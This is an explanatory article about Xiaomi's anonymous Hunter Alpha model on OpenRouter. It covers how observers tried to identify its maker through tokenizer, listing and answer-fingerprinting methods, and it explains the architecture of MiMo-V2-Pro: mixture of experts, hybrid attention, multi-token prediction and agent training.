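Xiaomi returned to first place that summer with MiMo-V2.5, from the series that followed MiMo-V2. On July 27, the Xiaomi executive Xu Jieyun announced that the model led both the weekly and monthly charts, according to *小米MiMo-V2.5登顶OpenRouter全球双榜* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. MiMo-V2.5 had processed 10.46 trillion tokens in the week, up from 1.46 trillion in May, and no other model passed 10 trillion. 钟 added that such growth does not automatically bring in revenue. The other four models in July's top five were also Chinese, two from DeepSeek and one each from Tencent and Zhipu, according to Eastmoney's *小米MiMo-V2.5登OpenRouter全球周榜、月榜第一* (2026).

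Leading the monthly chart is more impressive than leading for a few days, because a burst of curiosity rarely lasts a month. But the lead was temporary. Amplifying (2026) recorded MiMo-V2.5 in third place in late August, with about 9.9 trillion tokens a week, and by mid-September OpenRouter ranked it sixth, with 7.96 trillion.

OpenRouter's traffic has grown so much that comparing raw totals from different months is not very informative. MiMo-V2-Pro led the chart around April 1 with 4.39 trillion tokens in a week, a total that would not have made the top ten in late October. By then another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, had processed 46.9 trillion tokens in thirty days, a daily average above the 1 trillion that Xiaomi reported for Hunter Alpha's entire test.

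## Working out who made Hunter Alpha

During the week Hunter Alpha was anonymous, the most popular theory was that DeepSeek had made it and was testing V4. Supporters had six main clues, but each fit other developers as well as DeepSeek, and people who relied on them identified the wrong company. Better methods existed, and at least one blogger had used one a month earlier to identify another stealth model.

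### The six clues that pointed to DeepSeek

The first clue was Hunter Alpha's size, which OpenRouter listed as a trillion parameters. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site, described rumors that DeepSeek's V4 would have the same number. DeepSeek had not released a model that large (V3 had 671 billion parameters), but at least three other Chinese developers had: Moonshot with Kimi K2, Alibaba with Qwen3-Max and Ant Group with Ling-1T. People also had to trust the anonymous developer's figure, because nobody can count a model's parameters through an API.

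The rumored V4 had a context window of a million tokens, like Hunter Alpha, but so did many other models. Xi's *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 48 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog had a window of exactly 1,048,576 tokens, the figure on Hunter Alpha's listing. There were probably fewer in March, but two earlier stealth models with that window, Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, had turned out to be OpenAI's, and xAI had tested two with even larger ones. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds agents, told Reuters that the combination of a long context, reasoning ability and free access stood out. But stealth models on OpenRouter are normally free, so Hunter Alpha's price didn't help identify its maker.

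When Reuters tested the chatbot, it gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. This was the most specific match, but the date would fit any developer that stopped collecting data that spring. Many developers don't publish the date, so there is no reliable way to tell how many did.

The chatbot also described itself to Reuters as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", which at best narrowed the search to one country. *The Xiaomi Hunter Alpha Mystery* (Stewart, 2026) lists seven Chinese developers of large models besides DeepSeek: Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and Xiaomi.

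Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, thought that the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, was "probably the strongest signal". He argued that reasoning style is hard to disguise and reflects how a developer trained the model. This is sensible, but by March 2026 DeepSeek's style was no longer unique to DeepSeek. The company had published its R1 model and described its training, and R1's license allows other developers to train on its output, so any of them could have produced a model that reasoned like R1. Xiaomi's team leader had also worked at DeepSeek, so some resemblance would not be surprising.

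The last clue was timing, since Chinese outlets expected V4 in April and a company might well test a model in public a month before launch. But the rumored date was weak evidence because V4 had already missed earlier ones. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), a blog post from March 18, counted five missed release windows. The timing would also fit any other developer planning a launch that spring, and both Xiaomi and Alibaba turned out to have one planned.

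The six clues overlapped, so they were weaker evidence than six independent matches would have been. Suppose somebody starts with ten equally likely developers, including DeepSeek. A clue that fits DeepSeek and four others raises DeepSeek's chance from 10% to 20%. A second clue that fits the same five leaves it at 20%. The rumors about V4 partly described what the whole industry was building. Any Chinese company building a large model for agents in early 2026 was likely to want a long context window and a reasoning model, so the second and third matches added less than people assumed.

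### Umur Ozkul's objection and the Zhipu theory

Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha was "likely not DeepSeek V4". He had compared it with DeepSeek's existing models and found differences in its token-related behavior and architectural patterns. Reuters did not publish his measurements, so it isn't clear how large the differences were.

Ozkul's token evidence was probably stronger than his architectural evidence. Developers tend to keep the same tokenizer from one model to the next, so a new DeepSeek model that split text differently would have been unusual, but people expected DeepSeek V4 to have a new architecture. Ozkul was right that DeepSeek hadn't made Hunter Alpha, but Reuters did not quote him naming another developer.

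Intelligibberish mentioned testers who found Hunter Alpha more heavily censored than earlier DeepSeek models and weaker at mathematics. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, tried it on March 12 and thought it did "only okay" on reasoning problems. These impressions were slight evidence that DeepSeek hadn't made the model, since DeepSeek had a strong record in mathematics, but an unfinished test build might do badly for many reasons.

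The main rival theory was that Hunter Alpha belonged to Zhipu and would become GLM-6. Intelligibberish based this on the claim that the "same anonymous OpenRouter provider account" had earlier released Pony Alpha, which was Zhipu's GLM-5. This was very likely a misunderstanding. Both models' identifiers began with "openrouter/", but so did those of stealth models from other companies. The word "Alpha" didn't point to Zhipu either, since models from OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral had also carried it. Zhipu had launched GLM-5 only a month before, so GLM-6 would have been remarkably early.

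### Why the chatbot's answers were weak evidence

Reuters asked Hunter Alpha who had created it and got the reply "I only know my name, my parameter scale, and my context window length." OpenRouter's listing gave the same three facts. The most likely explanation is that the developer had put them in the system prompt, the normally hidden instructions that a provider adds before a user's message.

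A language model cannot look up who trained it. It answers questions about itself as it answers any others, from patterns in its training data and the text in the current prompt. A developer can change that answer by adding a sentence to the system prompt or including examples in training. The chatbot's reply to Reuters was also inconsistent with its other answers, in which it gave a nationality and a training cutoff.

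Training data can also lead a model to name the wrong company. The web is full of conversations with chatbots, and a model trained on them may learn to introduce itself as another model. Xi mentions that models from Ox Alpha's family had identified themselves as Claude when people ran them on their own computers.

Ox Alpha, the later stealth model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), shows how thoroughly a developer can suppress the right answer. Users tried about 300 times to get it to reveal its maker, and by Xi's account never got a credible answer. After Z.ai revealed the model's identity, Xi asked the public version similar questions and it identified itself as Z.ai's GLM, so the company had evidently removed the restriction.

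A cutoff date taken from the model's own description has the same weakness. A tester can instead ask about events from successive months and see where the answers fail, but this is also imprecise. When people tried it on Ox Alpha, the results suggested the older GLM-5 rather than the GLM-5.3 line the model belonged to.

### How to test a tokenizer

A tokenizer test avoids asking the model about itself. It uses the token counts that an API reports with each answer so that customers can check their bills. In February 2026, the blogger davedean, in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, explained the method and used it on Zhipu's first stealth model before anyone had confirmed the maker. It works like this:

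1. Send a short base prompt, such as "Hello", and note how many prompt tokens the API reports. Suppose it reports 2,014. Nearly all of them come from hidden instructions.
2. Send the same prompt with a probe string added, such as "Hello elephant". Suppose the API now reports 2,018 tokens.
3. Subtract the first number from the second. The probe takes up four tokens on this model.
4. Run the probe through the tokenizers of likely developers. Many are free to download from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. If a developer's tokenizer has a single token for "elephant", it doesn't match.
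5. Repeat with strings that tokenizers tend to split differently, such as long numbers, computer code, web addresses, emoji and text in several languages.

Subtraction removes the hidden instructions because they are the same in both requests. If T stands for the number of tokens in a piece of text, the calculation is

[T(hidden text) + T(base) + T(probe)] − [T(hidden text) + T(base)] = T(probe).

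This is exact as long as no token straddles the join between the base prompt and the probe.

The most useful probes are special tokens, the markers that a developer reserves for purposes such as showing where a text begins. A tokenizer counts its own marker as one token but usually breaks another developer's marker into ordinary pieces. davedean sent Pony Alpha 17 probes, including several of these, and compared the counts with four public tokenizers. Seven of the probes are shown here:

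| Probe | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Two words of Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GLM's opening markers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's start-of-text marker | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen's turn marker and a word | 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
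| **Matches out of 17** | | **16** | **11** | **10** | **10** |

GLM-4, an older Zhipu model, matched Pony Alpha on 16 of the 17 probes, and DeepSeek-V3 matched it on 10. Six of the probes, such as "Hello, world!", couldn't separate the candidates because all four tokenizers matched Pony Alpha on them. On the other 11, GLM-4 matched 10 and DeepSeek-V3 matched only four.

davedean took the one mismatch, on the emoji, as a sign that Zhipu had slightly updated its tokenizer for a new model. That was a convenient way to treat a failed match. Still, the other results were strong, and the conclusion that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5 turned out to be correct. Part of it came from outside the test: Zhipu was expected to release GLM-5 that month, and token counts alone could not have distinguished it from another new GLM model.

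### False matches and forged token counts

Xi used a variation of this test for Ox Alpha in August. Xi sent the same prompt to Ox Alpha and to known models on OpenRouter and compared the reported token counts, instead of downloading tokenizers. If two services use the same tokenizer, the prompt adds the same number of tokens to both counts. The difference between the counts is then the difference in length between their hidden instructions, and it stays the same however long the prompt is.

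Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on every usable probe in a set of 20. Another community tester, Shrey, had already noticed the constant gap in more than 600 requests that compared token counts on 44 strings. Three days after Xi's measurements, Z.ai confirmed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi then repeated four of the probes on the public version. The count for a long Chinese text fell from 198 to 123, and the count for a short Chinese question fell from 102 to 27, a drop of 75 in both cases. The extra tokens may have included the instruction to keep the maker's name secret.

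Short prompts alone would have misled Xi. On three short questions, models from StepFun, Tencent and Moonshot also showed constant or nearly constant gaps, and StepFun's was 75, the same as GLM's. On the full set of probes, StepFun's gap varied from 69 to 77 tokens, and the other two models' gaps also varied. Xi therefore accepts a match only if the gap is identical across short prompts and long texts in both Chinese and English. Testers have to exclude probes that give different counts when repeated before they look at the candidates, or they could discard whatever doesn't fit.

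Even a perfect match identifies only the tokenizer, not the company or the model. GLM-5.3-Flash had a new architecture but kept the tokenizer of older GLM models, so nobody could have detected the change from token counts. Anyone can also build on another developer's published model and keep its tokenizer. A match with DeepSeek would have been consistent with V4, a minor update to V3, or a model another company had trained from DeepSeek's published weights.

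A dishonest provider could also falsify the token counts. Xi simulated this by serving one of Moonshot's Kimi models while reporting the counts a GLM model would have produced. The service passed the tokenizer test perfectly, but when Xi asked it who had made it, it named Moonshot. Xi keeps the question as a cross-check because a model's description of itself is more informative when it contradicts what the operator wants people to believe.

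A mismatch in token counts is usually stronger evidence than a match. If Hunter Alpha's counts differed from those of DeepSeek's tokenizer on many probes, either DeepSeek had replaced its tokenizer or someone else made the model.

### Error messages and listing details

Testers can also provoke an error, for example by sending an invalid setting, too much text, or an image if the model accepts only text, and compare the result with errors from known services. Providers use different error codes and wording, and their content filters block different requests.

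Error messages are better evidence of who runs the server than of who trained the model. A cloud company hosting someone else's model may return its own errors, and unrelated providers may run the same server software. OpenRouter can also rewrite the messages, as it did for OpenAI's trial in 2025. An error that reaches the user unchanged can reveal a lot if it is distinctive, but otherwise it is little help. No published account of Hunter Alpha includes an error message that pointed to Xiaomi.

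Details on a listing are easier to check. For Ox Alpha, Xi started with the 48 models that had the same context window. Six of them had the same limit on answer length, and three of those also had the same reasoning settings. Of the three, only Ox Alpha itself was listed as accepting images and video as well as text. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 dropped out because its listing did not mention video, but Xi still treated it as the best candidate, since a developer's listing may not yet show everything a model can do.

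This approach works only if a close relative of the model is already in the catalog. OpenRouter listed GLM-5.3 before Ox Alpha appeared, but it listed MiMo-V2-Pro only once Xiaomi had revealed that it made Hunter Alpha. Xi also compared the listings of ten stealth models with the specifications of the finished products, and nine matched, including Hunter Alpha's. The exception was Polaris Alpha, whose listing gave a context window of 262,144 tokens, compared with 400,000 for the finished GPT-5.1. Xi already knew who had made all ten, so the comparison doesn't show that the method would have identified Xiaomi in March.

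### Fingerprints from one-word answers

If a provider hides or falsifies token counts, the model's answers may still identify it. Language models asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others, and Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used this bias as a test. When Bruckner asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Meta's Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

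Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter for ten kinds of one-word answer, including a random city, a favorite color and the result of a coin flip. He asked for each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and repeated each of the 40 combinations 30 times, or 15 for expensive models. The main settings left some randomness in the answers, and he turned off the models' reasoning so they answered immediately. The full study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

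He compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of answers differ. It is 0 if both models give each answer with the same frequency and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, if one model always picks 42 and another picks 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is about 0.31. Bruckner averaged this figure over the 40 combinations. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

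The method was good at checking a claimed identity. It wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal. Both rates rose to 10.6% with only eight combinations, or about 120 short answers.

Hunter Alpha posed a harder problem, because nobody had claimed an identity that a tester could check. For each model, Bruckner also looked up the most similar other model and guessed that they came from the same family. He was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. The results varied greatly by developer:

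- The method labelled 10 of the 12 GLM models correctly and never gave that label to another company's model.
- It recognized six of the eight DeepSeek models but also labelled about seven others as DeepSeek.
- It correctly recognized only one of 17 models from a mixed group of smaller developers.

A result pointing to Zhipu would therefore have been fairly convincing, but a result pointing to DeepSeek would have been wrong more often than right. Xiaomi might have been especially hard to identify. In Bruckner's study, the answers from the company's later MiMo-V2.5-Pro were most like those of Alibaba's Qwen models. If Hunter Alpha behaved similarly, a tester using this method in March would probably have named Alibaba.

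Bruckner could not have included Hunter Alpha in the full study anyway. He left out models that were only available for free, because OpenRouter's daily limits made it impractical to collect enough answers from them.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (November 2026) describes a classifier that identifies which of 51 models wrote a single reply, a list of 294 numbers, with 92.72% accuracy. It suits a customer who wants to know which of several known models a reseller is using, but it has to choose one of the 51, so it would always misidentify a model from a developer not represented among them.

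Older classifiers have the same difficulty with new models. Xi tried the eight questions from LLMmap, a method whose published classifier covers 52 models from before July 2024, on two recent GLM models. In 14 of 16 cases, a model's reply changed when Xi repeated the question, and the style of the replies did not distinguish the two models. Dewhurst faced the same problem with Hunter Alpha's reasoning, because recognizing a style requires examples from the right developer and hardly anybody was thinking of Xiaomi.

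### Whether anyone named Xiaomi before March 18

Two later accounts disagree about whether anyone suspected Xiaomi before the reveal. Stewart wrote that users had begun to work out the answer through "token matching and model behavior patterns" and that the evidence had pointed to Xiaomi for 48 hours before the company confirmed it. AlgeriaTech also mentioned tokenizer tests but said they showed only a resemblance to Chinese models, and it concluded, "Nobody guessed Xiaomi."

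Neither article names a tester, links to a result or gives the date of a test. AlgeriaTech also credits Hunter Alpha with more than a trillion tokens, but its prompt and completion totals add up to only 678 billion. It reports far more completion tokens than prompt tokens, while the one surviving daily count shows the opposite, as agents normally do. Given these problems, its claim that nobody guessed Xiaomi is too sweeping to accept, since a single forum post naming the company would disprove it.

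Stewart's version fits less well with what people published at the time. If Xiaomi had been a well-known suspect since March 16, Reuters and Intelligibberish would probably have mentioned it on March 18. Reuters discussed only DeepSeek, even though it had talked to Ozkul, who had studied the model's tokens. Intelligibberish considered DeepSeek and Zhipu. A few people may have suspected Xiaomi in a forum or a private chat, but no dated public test supports the claim that the community had identified it.

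Someone could have compared Hunter Alpha's token counts with those of MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi had published in December 2025. A match might have been ambiguous if another developer's tokenizer gave the same counts, but it would have given people a reason to add Xiaomi to the list of candidates. The main obstacle was that a tester had to think of Xiaomi first. When davedean compared Pony Alpha with four tokenizers, Xiaomi's wasn't among them.

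Anyone who sent Hunter Alpha suitable prompts that week and kept the reported token counts could still compare them with Xiaomi's published tokenizer. That would show whether the test could have worked, but not whether anyone ran it in time.

The identification itself no longer depends on any of these methods, since both Xiaomi and OpenRouter have confirmed it.

### How DeepSeek V4 compared with the rumors

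DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, in two sizes. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them to process each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion.

| | Rumored V4 | Hunter Alpha's listing | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
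| Date | As early as April | March 11 | April 24 | April 24 |

The rumors about V4 were right about its context window and, eventually, its April release. They were wrong about its size, which had made Hunter Alpha look so much like V4. V4's larger model had 60% more parameters than rumored, and its smaller one had less than a third as many. Hunter Alpha had never matched another rumor, repeated by Geeky Gadgets, that V4 would generate images and video, because it produced only text.

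Kilo's *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post written before the release, accurately predicted that DeepSeek would design V4 for very long inputs such as a whole software project. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has read, and for long inputs this store can fill the memory of the chips running it. DeepSeek reduced the store to 10% of its size in the previous model, V3.2, according to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026). It also trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. Hugging Face described the benchmark results as competitive but not the best available, and AINews called V4 roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

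On March 18, Intelligibberish wrote that Hunter Alpha's connection to DeepSeek would be "confirmed retroactively" if the model disappeared before V4 came out and V4 had similar characteristics. Xiaomi replaced Hunter Alpha with MiMo-V2-Pro that day, and five weeks later V4 arrived with a million-token context window and a design meant for agents. If Xiaomi had withdrawn its test build without claiming it, many people would have taken V4's release as proof that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's.

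## Judging the design of MiMo-V2-Pro

Hunter Alpha's listing disclosed only the model's size and context window. At the launch, Xiaomi added that MiMo-V2-Pro uses 42 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and inherits its basic design from MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers could then study that design, because Xiaomi had already published Flash's parameters and explained how the model was built in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). In April, Xiaomi published the successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with a full list of its dimensions.

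MiMo-V2.5-Pro is a useful stand-in for MiMo-V2-Pro. It came out five weeks later with the same context window and number of active parameters, and its 1.02 trillion total parameters are consistent with the "over 1T" Xiaomi gave for the older model. Xiaomi credited V2.5-Pro's better coding to more post-training, the stage that turns a model of raw text into an assistant or agent. The two models therefore probably share most of their earlier training.

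### What a trillion total and 42 billion active parameters mean

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to run for each token. The router learns its choices in training, so an "expert" doesn't necessarily correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry.

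Xiaomi did not give MiMo-V2-Pro's number of experts at launch. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, the model card for the successor, that model has 384 experts in each of 69 layers and uses eight per layer for any one token. The card also gives the experts' dimensions. If each expert has the usual three weight matrices, the published totals can be worked out:

- One expert: 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37.7 million parameters
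- All experts: 37.7 million × 384 × 69 = 1.0 trillion
- Experts used for one token: 37.7 million × 8 × 69 = 20.8 billion

The parts that every token uses, mainly attention, add about 21 billion parameters to both sums, bringing them to the published 1.02 trillion total and 42 billion active parameters. The experts contain nearly all of the model's parameters, but only about half of those used for any one token.

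The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert might be used for the next token, so all of them must be kept in memory. At one byte per parameter, the precision in which Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the parameters take up about 1,020 gigabytes. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, a setup guide for widely used serving software, specifies eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Very few individuals own such a machine, so publishing a model of this size mainly helps companies and hosting services.

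The active parameters determine how much calculation each token takes. Using all 1.02 trillion parameters would take about 24 times as much. Activating only a fraction of them is the main reason a trillion-parameter model can be cheap to run, but only if the machine is busy. With one user, the machine holds 384 experts per layer in memory and uses eight for each token. If it processed 100 tokens at once and the router spread them evenly, about 88% of the experts in each layer would be used. A large API service can keep its machines busy this way, but a company running a private copy for a few programmers would pay for a lot of idle memory.

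Neither parameter count measures a model's quality, though the total seems to matter for factual knowledge. According to the Flash report, Flash, with 309 billion parameters, knew fewer facts than larger models. It scored 20.6 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has more than three times as many parameters, scored 35.3. But training can change a model greatly without changing its size. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on a later series, describes a Pro model that also has 1.02 trillion total and 42 billion active parameters. Reinforcement learning alone raised that model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE from 58.4 to 72.6.

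### How hybrid attention works

For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key to get a score, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their weights. Tokens with higher weights therefore have more influence on what the model does next.

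The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. In an ordinary model, every layer keeps an entry for every token in the conversation, so the cache grows with the length of the text. The work of reading a prompt grows even faster, because the model compares each token with all those before it. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons.

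Hybrid attention avoids most of this by using two kinds of layer. In Flash, they work as follows:

1. A local layer compares the current token only with the most recent 128 tokens. It can discard the keys and values of anything older. The technical term is sliding-window attention, since the window moves forward with the text.
2. Five local layers follow one another. Each can use what the one below it gathered, so information can travel back about 640 tokens through the five.
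3. A global layer then compares the token with the entire context and keeps every key and value. A function name from 200,000 tokens earlier can reach the current token here.
4. The pattern repeats, and later local layers work with whatever the global layer found.

Flash has eight of these six-layer blocks, but its first layer is global instead of local, so it has 39 local and nine global layers.

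A window of 128 tokens is very small, about a hundred English words, and earlier researchers had found that such windows could badly damage a model's performance. Xiaomi used a technique called an attention sink, which it took from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Normally the weights have to add up to 1, so a layer must take information from somewhere even if nothing in its window is relevant. The sink adds a learned number to the calculation:

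weight of token j = exp(score of j) ÷ [exp(sink) + sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens]

Suppose all 128 tokens in the window have a score of 0 and the sink is 5. The tokens' combined weight is 128 ÷ (e⁵ + 128), or about 46%. The remaining 54% goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the layer's output. This lets the layer largely ignore its window when nothing in it is useful.

Xiaomi tested the idea on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters and no experts. It trained four versions in the same way and compared them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on two tests of long inputs, NoLiMa and MRCR:

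| Version | MMLU | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers global | 57.3 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| Hybrid, 128-token window, no sink | 54.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hybrid, 128-token window, sink | 58.3 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| Hybrid, 512-token window, sink | 58.3 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

The sink more than made up for the loss on MMLU. More surprisingly, the larger window did much worse on long inputs. Xiaomi hypothesizes that a tiny window forces the global layers to handle everything distant, whereas a 512-token window leads the local layers to take on part of that job and do it badly.

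These results support Flash's design better than MiMo-V2-Pro's. Xiaomi extended the test models only to about 32,000 tokens of context, and it varied the window size and the sink but not the proportion of global layers. The report calls this work on architecture preliminary.

### From 5:1 to 7:1

For MiMo-V2-Pro, Xiaomi raised the ratio of local to global layers from 5:1 to 7:1. Assume that the window is still 128 tokens and that a stored token takes up the same space in every layer. With a full context of 1,048,576 tokens, the average layer then stores

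- at 5:1, (5 × 128 + 1,048,576) ÷ 6 = about 175,000 tokens
- at 7:1, (7 × 128 + 1,048,576) ÷ 8 = about 131,000 tokens.

An all-global model would store 1,048,576 tokens in every layer. Compared with that, the 5:1 ratio reduces the cache to about a sixth and the 7:1 ratio to about an eighth, so moving from 5:1 to 7:1 cuts the cache by a further 25%. Almost all of the remaining cache is in the global layers, so shrinking the 128-token window further would save almost nothing.

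The drawback of having fewer global layers is that the model has fewer opportunities to look up distant text. Following a chain of references through a long document might require several such lookups, one after another. It is hard to say how much this matters, because training also affects how well the model uses its global layers.

The 7:1 figure may also describe the repeating pattern of layers rather than the overall count. Xiaomi gives the ratio for MiMo-V2.5-Pro as 6:1, with 60 local and 10 global layers. A global layer in every eighth position from 8 to 64, plus one at each end of the 70-layer stack, would produce those totals with a repeating pattern of 7:1. Xiaomi similarly calls Flash 5:1, although its 39 local and nine global layers make the overall ratio 4.3:1. This explanation is a guess, but rearranging the layers of a trillion-parameter model would normally require a lot of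 retraining, so Xiaomi is unlikely to have changed the layout within five weeks. If MiMo-V2-Pro also has 60 local and 10 global layers, its average layer stores about 150,000 tokens at full context length, a seventh of what it would store if every layer were global.

With MiMo-V2.5-Pro's dimensions and two bytes per stored number, a million-token conversation needs a cache of about 54 gigabytes with hybrid attention. If all 70 layers used global attention, it would need 376 gigabytes. The eight H200 chips have only about 108 gigabytes left after loading the model, so they could hold one such conversation with hybrid attention but couldn't fit the larger cache.

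Despite its higher ratio, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's cache grows about 2.2 times as fast as Flash's as the conversation gets longer. It has one more global layer than Flash, and each of its global layers stores twice as much per token.

### Why the model does not "skim" 85% of the text

MiMo-V2-Pro's 7:1 ratio means that seven of every eight layers, or 87.5%, use local attention. VentureBeat's launch-day article misread the ratio as a division of the text, comparing the model to a researcher in a library who can "skim" 85% of the material and concentrate on the 15% that matters most.

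Local layers examine the latest 128 tokens closely and have no direct access to earlier ones, so they don't skim anything. Global layers can draw on every token in the prompt. Both kinds of layer process each sentence as the model moves past it, and no component picks out the most relevant 15% beforehand. The analogy would suit DeepSeek's sparse attention better, because that design selects which earlier tokens to attend to.

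The mistake could lead a developer to expect the wrong failures. With hybrid attention, every layer covers recent text well, and the risk is that the model fails to connect it to something thousands of tokens back. A model that skimmed most of a document would instead be prone to missing details anywhere in it, including the last paragraph.

### What happens with very long inputs

The savings in these calculations are theoretical, and Xiaomi did not get them immediately. *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, published by Xiaomi, explains that the serving software Xiaomi chose when it launched its API stored the full cache even for local layers. Xiaomi's engineers had to rebuild the cache with separate storage for the two kinds of layer. In the part of the system that generates answers, this increased capacity about fivefold, somewhat less than the theoretical sevenfold.

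Long inputs also remain slow to process. In Xiaomi's measurements, the MiMo-V2.5 series processed 16,000 tokens of new text at about 12% of its normal rate when a million tokens came before them. The global layers still have to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Developers who give an agent the entire history of a project can expect to wait longer than those who give it only the relevant files.

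The evidence suggests that MiMo-V2-Pro struggles to use so much text. Xiaomi's model card for MiMo-V2.5-Pro includes results from GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark that fills the prompt with a network of nodes with random-looking names. The model has to find all the nodes a certain number of steps from a starting point, or list the nodes that lead directly to a given one. MiMo-V2-Pro's scores fell rapidly beyond 128,000 tokens and reached 0.00 on both tasks at a million. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 0.37 and 0.62 at that length.

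Xiaomi ran this test itself and used it to promote the newer model, so it had an incentive to choose a benchmark on which the older one did badly. But it had little reason to invent a score of zero for its own flagship from five weeks earlier. If the two models do share a layout, training is a more likely cause of the zero than a shortage of global layers.

GraphWalks is harder than many real tasks, and a model that fails it may still find one clearly worded clause in a long contract. But Xiaomi said at launch that the million-token window could "comfortably support" demanding work in OpenClaw, and that work often depends on connecting scattered details. The advertised window is the most text the model will accept. A cautious user would have treated about 128,000 tokens as MiMo-V2-Pro's limit until tests on their own material showed otherwise.

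### How multi-token prediction speeds up answers

A language model normally produces one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the active parameters and the cache from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Multi-token prediction uses the spare arithmetic capacity to produce several tokens per read.

A small add-on module drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat" and the module drafts "on the sofa". The main model calculates what it would have written at each of the three positions and gets "on", "the" and "mat". It accepts the first two words and replaces "sofa" with "mat", so one pass produces three words instead of one. If it had accepted the entire draft, it would also have added a fourth word.

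The main model accepts or rejects each drafted word, so a bad draft wastes a little computation but shouldn't make the answer worse. Checking is faster than writing because the drafted words are already there, so the model can process all the positions at once.

Flash drafts three tokens at a time, so it can produce at most four per pass. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, it averaged about 3.6 on web development code, which is repetitive and easy to predict, and fewer on difficult exam questions. In tests with 16,000 tokens of input, 3.6 tokens per pass made generation 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast, depending on how many requests the machine was handling. The speedup is smaller than 3.6 because drafting and checking take time.

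Xiaomi said only that MiMo-V2-Pro has "a lightweight MTP (Multi-Token Prediction) layer" that makes generation fast, without giving the number of drafted tokens or a measured speedup. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has three drafting modules, which Xiaomi says roughly triple its output speed.

Agents may have benefited less than these figures suggest. Xiaomi later found that its servers were not preparing the drafting modules while processing the prompt, so the main model rejected most of the drafts for the first 128 tokens of an answer. Many agent steps, such as a command to open a file, are shorter than that. After Xiaomi fixed the problem in the MiMo-V2.5 series, drafting made generation of those first 128 tokens 2.3 times as fast.

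### Training on agent frameworks

Xiaomi said it trained MiMo-V2-Pro with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "across complex, diverse agent scaffolds", another term for agent frameworks. The variety matters because frameworks differ in how they describe tools, report errors and shorten long histories. A model trained in only one framework may learn its conventions and make mistakes in another. Xiaomi did not disclose which frameworks or how many tasks it used.

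The technical report on Flash describes such training in much more detail. Xiaomi first fine-tuned Flash on millions of example answers, then used reinforcement learning on several kinds of agent work, including about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 web searches and 50,000 tasks with other tools. Most of the coding tasks came from problems people reported on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

For each coding task, Xiaomi's system set up a copy of the project in an isolated environment. Flash could run commands, replace text in files and declare the task finished. Xiaomi prescribed no procedure, so Flash had to learn useful steps on its own, such as reproducing a bug before editing the code. Automated tests then checked the result and determined the reward. Xiaomi could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

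This method suits agents because the model is trained on entire jobs, including recovering from its own mistakes. It is weaker where no automatic test exists. For web pages, Xiaomi recorded videos of the results and had another model judge their appearance and function. This is less reliable than an automatic test.

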